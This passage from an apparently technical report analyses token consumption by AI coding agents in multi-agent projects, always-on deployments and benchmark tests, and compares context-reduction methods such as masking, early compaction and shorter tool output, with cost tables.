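The small size of the jobs is a better explanation. The tasks ranged from generating Fibonacci numbers to building a chess game, and ChatDev wrote each program from scratch, so the agents had no existing code to explore. In the coding stage, input was 6.9% of tokens. In the review stage, the agents passed the whole program back and forth and revised it, which produces a lot of output for each token read.

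The runs were also too short for much re-reading to build up. Each task used between 17,280 and 40,000 reasoning tokens. If reasoning made up 21.6% of the tokens in every task, the totals ranged from about 80,000 to 185,000 tokens. The coding agent in the worked example passes 185,000 tokens on its eighth step.

Salim and colleagues attribute the large share of tokens used for review to conversation between agents. But a single agent also has to check its work, and they didn't run one on the same tasks. Their result shows that checking uses more tokens than writing, but not how much of that comes from having several agents.

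### Projects that ran for days

The largest published totals come from people who ran groups of agents on one big project and reported the results themselves.

| Project | Agents | Duration | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | two weeks | 2 billion (probably) | not reported | 140 million |
| Bun rewrite | up to about 64 | 11 days | 5.9 billion | 72 billion | 690 million |
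| Cursor's web browser | hundreds | close to a week | not reported | not reported | not reported |

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. Each agent claimed a task, finished it, and then started a new session with an empty context. Nearly 2,000 sessions produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

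Carlini reports 2 billion input tokens, which probably leaves out cache reads. At the prices SyFI lists for Opus 4.6, the output cost $3,500 and the input cost at most $12,500, the price if all of it was written to a five-minute cache. That leaves about $4,000 of the roughly $20,000 total, enough for 8 billion tokens of cache reads. If the 2 billion tokens were ordinary input instead, the remaining money would cover 13 billion. The full count would then be roughly 10 billion to 15 billion tokens. The project's ratio of input to output also suggests that cache reads were left out. It had 14 reported input tokens per output token, close to the 12.5 *fresh* input tokens per output token in TraceLab.

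Starting with an empty context keeps token use low in later steps, but Carlini found that each new agent spent a lot of time getting oriented in the project. The agents also duplicated work when they tried to compile the Linux kernel: all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Together they used tokens at 16 times the rate of one agent but made about as much progress as one agent would. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent got a different set of files and found different bugs.

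Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic owns it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. This is the most useful of the three accounts because it reports each type of token separately. The rewrite used 78.6 billion tokens in total, and 92% of the input tokens came from the cache.

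If 64 agents had worked nonstop for 11 days, each would have used about 4.7 million tokens an hour, a quarter of the typical rate. The true rate per agent was higher, because 64 was the peak number of agents and a slow disk sometimes froze the work for minutes at a time. Short contexts probably account for some of the difference too. If the agents wrote as much per step as those in TraceLab, their average step had about 59,000 input tokens, compared with TraceLab's 154,000. Sumner had at least two agents review every change, and these reviewers saw only the change, without the history behind it.

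The finished rewrite added about a million lines, so the agents wrote nearly 700 output tokens per added line. Much of that output went into reviews, repairs and code that other agents later replaced.

The project also shows how inaccurate it can be to estimate token use from dollar cost. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000. At TraceLab's blended price of $0.73 per million tokens, that would be 226 billion tokens, almost three times the true total.

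Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, wrote over a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. Lin gives the token use only as "trillions", without a breakdown. Willison linked to the account in January 2026, under the same title.

That figure must include input tokens, because writing a trillion output tokens in a week would take nearly 90,000 agents at the typical rate. Processing a trillion tokens of all types in a week would take about 300 agents, which fits Lin's description. Two trillion would require about 600 agents, longer contexts, or tokens from more than one of Cursor's experiments.

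Cursor's first design had the same weakness as Carlini's kernel work. The agents coordinated through a shared file that only one could change at a time, and 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Lin then split the agents into planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out without coordinating with each other, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each cycle started fresh, which also kept contexts from growing all week.

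These accounts come from companies that sell agents or the models behind them, and people rarely publish token counts for large projects that failed. The accounts show how many tokens a successful project can use, but a typical attempt may use a different number.

*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a blog post by rulestack, describes even higher use per request. A single prompt ran for 23 hours, and 22 long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. This is an anecdote from one unusual run, which was about 45 times as large as the agent's median run of 79.8 million tokens given on the same blog. The total is physically plausible, since it averages 6.7 million tokens per agent-hour if the main agent and all 22 helpers worked throughout.

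### Agents that are always on

Some agents run all day and prompt the model at intervals. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, does this with a "heartbeat". According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it sends the model a prompt every 30 minutes by default, asking it to read a checklist and report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the software discards the reply. The heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the model processes the whole conversation each time.

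The news site Notebookcheck relayed one user's report of about 25 such checks in a night, each with about 120,000 tokens of context. Together they used about 3 million tokens and found nothing to do. A full day of checks would use 5.8 million tokens, the same as four average coding requests.

Each check cost about $0.75 for 120,000 tokens, which matches Claude Opus's price of $6.25 per million tokens for writing to a five-minute cache. The checks were too far apart to reuse the cache, so the model seems to have processed the whole context again each time, instead of reading it from the cache for $0.06.

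OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs in separate sessions. If each session starts with 20,000 tokens and needs one step, 48 checks a day use less than a million tokens.

Standing instructions add tokens to every call, whether or not the agent has work to do. OpenClaw, for example, inserts a file describing the agent's character and limits into each call (*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, 2026). *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 24 hours of activity from three deployed agents, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent. In one long session, standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the first step's input. By step 261, the context had reached 166,721 tokens, of which 84.3% was history and the remaining 26,000 or so were standing text and the user's messages. Reading 26,000 tokens at each of 261 steps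 would take about 6.8 million tokens.

Agents also call the model for auxiliary tasks, such as compaction, which summarizes an agent's context. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in the coding agent's sessions, which averaged 176,000 input tokens, 5,000 output tokens and 156 seconds each. Together they used about 560 million input tokens. All other auxiliary calls in this deployment, such as safety checks and tests for whether an agent was stuck in a loop, used 6.5 million.

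The median coding session was idle for 80% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. Because the provider's cache expired after five minutes, 59.4% of sessions lost their cached context at least once, and reprocessing that context made up 31.5% of the total cost.

Agents working for different people also look up the same things. In the search agent's trace, 27% of the distinct queries came up more than once, and those accounted for 67.3% of all searches. A shared cache of search results would save time and fees but not tokens, because every agent would still have to read the results.

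Even a busy set of scheduled agents can use fewer tokens than one developer's agents in heavy use. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) reports that daily token use in its Agentic Workflows project nearly doubled over April and May, to a peak of 138 million. One agent running at the typical rate would use that many tokens in seven hours.

### A thousand agents

The hourly rate for one agent gives a rough idea of what a large group demands of the machines that run the model. A typical agent-hour has 18.9 million cached input tokens, 0.84 million fresh input tokens and 67,200 output tokens. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by 3,600 gives the load per second:

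- 18,700 output tokens
- 234,000 fresh input tokens
- 5.2 million cached input tokens

The agents start about 36 steps a second. At any moment, roughly 410 of them are generating text and the rest are waiting for tools. The average context is 154,000 tokens, so the servers have to keep about 154 million tokens in memory for all 1,000 agents. That would take 22.7 terabytes at Qwen3-8B's memory use per token, or 3.8 terabytes at gpt-oss-20b's. In four hours at this pace, the agents would use as many tokens as the whole Bun rewrite.

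The fresh input figure is too high for agents that never pause, because TraceLab's fresh input includes contexts whose cache expired while people were away. Based on SyFI's estimate of how much fresh input would remain if the cache never expired during those pauses, fresh input would fall to about 126,000 tokens a second, and cached input would rise by the same amount.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

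| 1,000 agents | Output per second | Fresh input per second | Cached input per second | Context held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab's rates, no pauses | 18,700 | 234,000 | 5.2 million | 154 million |
| No expired caches | 18,700 | 126,000 | 5.4 million | 154 million |
| Working 20% of the time | 3,700 | 47,000 | 1.0 million | 154 million |
| Same first 20,000 tokens in every context | 18,700 | 234,000 | 5.2 million | 134 million |
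| Contexts averaging 45,000 tokens | 18,700 | 234,000 | 1.4 million | 45 million |

Idle time cuts processing by four fifths but leaves storage unchanged. The servers could drop the contexts of idle agents and hold only 31 million tokens, but each of those agents would then need to process about 154,000 tokens again before it could continue. If all 1,000 agents resumed within one minute, this reprocessing would add 2.6 million fresh tokens a second, 11 times the normal load. Agents all scheduled to resume on the hour could cause such a peak.

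If every agent's context starts with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the servers need only one copy of them. This saves only 13% of the storage, and somewhat less if several servers each keep a copy. Agents that branch off from one long session would save much more. If they had their first 100,000 tokens in common, the group would need to hold only 54 million tokens.

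Shorter contexts reduce both storage and cached reading. The last row uses the average context of the subagents in the engineer's log and assumes that everything else stays the same, including how much the agents write. Total input falls by 71%.

Real groups of agents may fall short of these rates if they share machines. Chang and colleagues measured how quickly a model generated output for a request with 10,000 tokens of context. Each output token took 80% longer when the same server also handled two requests with 128,000 tokens each. If a provider puts many long-context agents on the same hardware, each will use fewer tokens per hour and take longer to finish.

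## How far can token use be cut without losing the work?

In the most successful tests, compacting the context early cut a coding agent's tokens by about three quarters without lowering its success rate. Most other methods save much less. Some shorten the context but make the provider process more text from scratch, and others lead the agent to take extra steps to recover lost information.

### What halving each part would save

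Token use depends on the starting context, the growth per step and the number of steps, as the formula for total input shows. The table shows the effect of halving each one in turn in the 50-step example, with costs at Claude Opus prices and perfect caching. A task that begins partway through a session also carries history from earlier tasks, so the last row adds 88,400 tokens, the median in the engineer's log.

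| What is halved | Input before | Input after | Fewer tokens | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting context | 3.14 million | 2.64 million | 16% | 11% |
| Growth per step | 3.14 million | 2.07 million | 34% | 28% |
| Number of steps | 3.14 million | 1.03 million | 67% | 58% |
| Carried-over history | 7.56 million | 5.35 million | 29% | 22% |

About 520 of the 1,750 tokens added at each step are the model's own output, so halving that growth by trimming tool results alone would take a 71% cut in them.

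### A new session for every task

Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would cut cached input by 76%, from 945.7 million to 228.2 million tokens. They kept every call in the engineer's log and subtracted the history carried over from earlier tasks. Cache writes would rise from 48.6 million to 67.4 million tokens, because each new session has to process its instructions again.

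The 76% is an upper bound because the calculation leaves out any calls needed to recover lost information, but an agent could make a fair number of them and still save tokens. A five-step task with 88,400 tokens of inherited history takes about 616,000 input tokens. A new session that starts with 31,300 tokens could take nine extra steps to look things up and still use slightly fewer. The calculation can't show whether the agent would do the work as well.

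The saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens. At Opus prices, the recalculated log would cost about 27% less. At Claude Fable 5.2's price ratios, where a cache write costs 50 times as much as a cache read, it would cost about 5% more. Both estimates include the cost of reprocessing old history after long pauses, which new sessions would avoid, so the actual cost could be lower.

### Hiding old tool results

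In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, tested two ways to limit how much an agent's context grows during a task. They ran the open-source program SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. One method, called masking, replaced all but the ten latest tool results with a short placeholder. The other had a model summarize older steps, 21 at a time, and kept the latest ten in full.

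| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, masking | Solved, summaries | Cost change, masking | Cost change, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | −51% | −55% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | −10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | −53% | −50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | −56% | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | −57% | −55% |

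Both methods roughly halved the cost in most setups. Only Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer problems. Summaries also made some runs longer. Qwen3-Coder took 15% more steps with summaries than with its full history, perhaps because a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

The best number of results to keep depends on the agent program. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent but much worse in OpenHands, where it took 58 to match summarizing.

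### Editing the context breaks the cache

Masking changes text in the middle of the prompt, so the server can't reuse its cached computation for anything after that point. An agent that keeps only the ten latest results masks another one at every step from the eleventh result onward.

*The Physical Cost of Context* (2026) measured the effect of masking in 100 attempts at coding tasks. Masking cut total input by 33% but raised fresh input by 609%, because the cached share of input fell from about 96% to 53%. The runs took 37% longer, and the processors' estimated energy use more than doubled. The agent solved 26 tasks with masking and 29 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

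Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when removing text pays for itself:

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Here B is the number of tokens removed, R is the number of steps still to come, S is the number of tokens that follow the removed ones, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the ordinary input price. Suppose an agent removes a 1,000-token result that has 5,000 tokens after it. The removal breaks even after 45 more steps if cached tokens cost a tenth of the ordinary price, and after 195 more steps at Fable 5.2's ratio of a fortieth.

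Yang and colleagues then repeated the JetBrains comparison on 201 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, using open-weight models and a simpler agent. They calculated each run's cost twice, once with cached tokens at a tenth of the ordinary price and once with no discount. The undiscounted cost roughly tracks total token use, because output is a small part of it. The table shows the change relative to keeping the full history.

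| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, cached at a tenth | Qwen3.6-27B, no discount | Qwen3-Coder-30B, cached at a tenth | Qwen3-Coder-30B, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask all but the latest ten results | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% |
| Mask ten results at a time | +5% | −22% | +12% | −4% |
| Mask only when the rule is met | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% |
| Summarize | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% |

None of these methods measurably changed the share of problems these two models solved. JetBrains's method saved tokens but roughly doubled the cost at a typical cache discount. In SWE-agent, the program JetBrains had used, the method likewise cut costs by 29% with no cache discount but raised them by 101% when cached tokens were billed at a tenth of the normal price. JetBrains's finding that its method halved costs is hard to reconcile with these results unless the prices it used included little discount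 for caching, although the models also differed.

Yang and colleagues recalculated the unmasked runs as if the same actions had taken place with masking, to see how much of the increase came from the cache. For Qwen3.6-27B, broken caching accounted for 90 of the 116 percentage points. Most of the rest came from changes in the agent's behavior, such as rereading files.

Masking in larger batches avoids most of the broken caching, but it can still make the agent do extra work. In SWE-agent, the two gentler masking methods would have saved 14–22% if the agent had acted as before, but it took 23 to 28 more steps, which canceled the saving.

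Masking can be worthwhile in long runs because each removal saves tokens over more steps. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps, and masking by the rule cut its cost by 13% even with cached tokens at a tenth of the ordinary price. It also solved 7.8 percentage points more problems, because fewer runs overflowed the context window. But none of the 33 combinations of method, model and agent program stayed cheaper than keeping everything across the full range of current prices.

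All of these tests used open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. There is less evidence for commercial models. Wisznia and colleagues cite another study in which rewriting the context at every call reduced input tokens but raised the estimated cost for Claude Opus and Kimi.

The effect of masking on search agents' success can vary by model. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that masking raised one Qwen model's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points and left gpt-oss-120b's almost unchanged. Nearly all the extra tokens came from questions the agent answered correctly without masking but incorrectly with it.

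### Compacting early

Compaction also breaks the cache, but only once each time the context fills. The agent then works for many steps in a short context that the provider can cache normally.

*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses no summaries. When the context reaches a limit, the program deletes long tool results and shortens old tool calls to the command and its target. It keeps the task description and the latest steps in full. At the next compaction, it also discards everything left over from the previous one. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with costs per task that assume perfect caching.

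| Context limit | Kimi K2.6: solved | Kimi K2.6: cost | GLM 5.1: solved | GLM 5.1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's full window | 59.2% | $0.40 | 49.8% | $0.54 |
| 32,000 tokens | 61.4% | $0.24 | 53.2% | $0.34 |
| 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | $0.19 | 54.3% | $0.27 |
| 8,000 tokens | 50.0% | $0.25 | 44.9% | $0.19 |

With a 16,000-token limit, GLM's spending on cached input fell from $0.427 to $0.087 per task. At its cache price of $0.26 per million tokens, that is a drop in use from 1.64 million cached tokens to 0.33 million. Spending on fresh input and output rose by half, from $0.121 to $0.181. Total token use therefore fell by about three quarters and total cost by half.

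The higher success rates are within the margins of error, so the safest reading is that moderate compaction did no harm. An 8,000-token limit did do harm, and Kimi's runs cost more with it than with a 16,000-token limit. The savings were also smaller on shorter tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a 16,000-token limit cut Kimi's cost only from $0.19 to $0.17, and the share of tasks it solved fell from 73.9% to 71.9%.

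Frequent small edits to the context also did worse than occasional large ones here. A sliding window, which drops the oldest steps whenever the context is full, cost 7–9% more on SWE-bench Verified than keeping the full history.

Newer models seem to tolerate compaction well on long tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied the limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found little change in scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest limit but about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. These results come from only a few tasks per benchmark.

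Scores can also miss some of what a summary leaves out. On tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. Salle and colleagues found that summaries from real coding sessions left out 6% of feature requests and 36% of instructions about how to work. An agent can recover its progress from the files it has written, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

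*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. It used 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three trial runs, and accuracy after compaction averaged 56.7%. Accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat without compaction, because an agent that solves a task three times in a row won't always solve it a fourth time. But even the best model reached only 68.5%.

### Shorter tool results and instructions

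Shortening tool results can make an agent use more tokens overall. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a test of RTK, a program that shortens command output before an agent reads it. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, although the completion rate held steady. When the missing text mattered, the agent reopened the original output or ran the command again, which added steps and carried more context forward.

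Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they cut long results before adding them to the context. The cache stayed intact, but runs grew from 52 to 60 commands and cost 4% more. Savings therefore have to be measured over the whole task.

GitHub later built a more selective compressor that shortens only repetitive text, such as installation and test logs, and leaves source code and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged. GitHub tested the compressor and three other changes in separate experiments with users of its Copilot agent.

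| Change | Part of the formula | Saving in AI credits |
|---|---|---|
| Compress repetitive command output | Growth per step | 5.5% |
| Remove line numbers from files the agent reads | Growth per step | 3.1% |
| Shorten the instructions for starting subagents | Starting context | 2.9% |
| Deliver background results without an extra call | Number of steps | 2.3% |

GitHub detected no material loss of quality in the versions it released. But an early version of the shorter instructions made independent subagents run one after another instead of in parallel. GitHub stopped that experiment, added a test for the behavior and changed one sentence in the instructions.

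The shorter instructions removed about 1,300 tokens per step, or 1.8% of all prompt tokens in a session. Removing 1,300 tokens from the starting context of the 50-step example gives a similar saving of 2.1%.

Loading tool descriptions only when an agent needs them would also shrink the starting context. Halving that context in the 50-step example would save 500,000 tokens, but five extra steps spent finding tools would cancel the saving. The agent would also have to add each new description at the end of its context, because inserting it near the top would break the cache.

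### Fewer steps

In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding runs. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost, while the average size of tool results explained 4%. The link between steps and cost is partly arithmetic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. The analysis doesn't show that agents could have succeeded with fewer steps.

An agent can save steps by making several tool calls at once. Agents in TraceLab made an average of only 1.2 calls per step, which SyFI sees as an opportunity to combine more of them. But combining calls saves less than avoiding them, because all the results still enter the context. The 50-step agent would use 50% fewer input tokens if it did the same work in 25 steps, and 67% fewer if it needed to do only half the work. An agent can't combine calls when one depends on the result of another.

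Another approach is to give the agent relevant code at the start so that it searches less. Yang and colleagues supplied up to about 14,000 tokens of such code. Agents read and searched 18–34% less, but their runs cost 33–42% more if cached tokens were priced at a tenth of the ordinary rate, and 25–33% more if they were not discounted. The agents did not solve measurably more problems. Agents that weren't given the code never opened about 80% of it, so most of the added text didn't save any searching.

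A shorter hint of three likely functions, about 1,200 tokens in all, worked better. It gave a third to a half of the reduction in searching, and the change in cost ranged from a 12% decrease to a 5% increase. Concrete task descriptions and moderate effort settings also save tokens, largely by reducing the number of steps.

### Smaller models

A smaller model can lower a task's cost while raising its token count. If Claude Haiku 4.5, at a fifth of Opus's price per token, needed 60 steps for the 50-step job, it would use 37% more input tokens but still cost about 74% less. The costs would be equal at about 145 steps, when Haiku would have processed nearly seven times as many tokens as Opus. These figures assume that Haiku finishes the job without having to repeat a failed run.

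Switching to a smaller model for a single step is less attractive, because that model has nothing in its cache and has to process the whole context afresh. Haiku's ordinary input price is twice Opus's cached input price, so the input for one step with a 100,000-token context would cost 10 cents on Haiku and 5 cents on Opus.

An agent can avoid this by sending the smaller model only the tool result it needs to shorten. In Kumar's calculations, doing so for nearly every result over 200 tokens saved 11–19%. Doing it only for the largest results lost money in half of the settings, because such results were rare and often came too late in a run for the savings to cover the cost of the extra call. Cutting the text without using a model saved just as much. Kumar didn't test how either method affected task success.

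Having a smaller model write summaries can also lower the quality of the work. When Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries in Salle and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's stayed about the same.

### Which savings combine?

Savings from a shorter starting context and slower context growth add together, because they affect separate terms of the formula. In the 50-step example, halving the starting context saves 16% of the input and halving the growth rate saves 34%, for a total of 50%. Savings from fewer steps multiply with these, so halving the number of steps as well would leave 16% of the original input.

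Savings overlap when two methods remove the same text. An agent that starts a new session for each task rarely fills its context, so compaction has little left to remove. Masking and summarizing both discard old tool results, and combining them can raise the cost. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that a tuned combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone on 50 problems, but an untuned one was less efficient. On long programming tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding masking to summaries raised the cost from $8.10 to $12.84 per problem, because the extra edits kept invalidating the cache.

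Keeping useless text out of the context from the start is the easiest approach to combine with other methods, because it doesn't break the cache or leave the agent needing to recover removed text. GitHub's four savings would together cut costs by about 13% if they were independent, though GitHub cautions that their effects may not simply add up.
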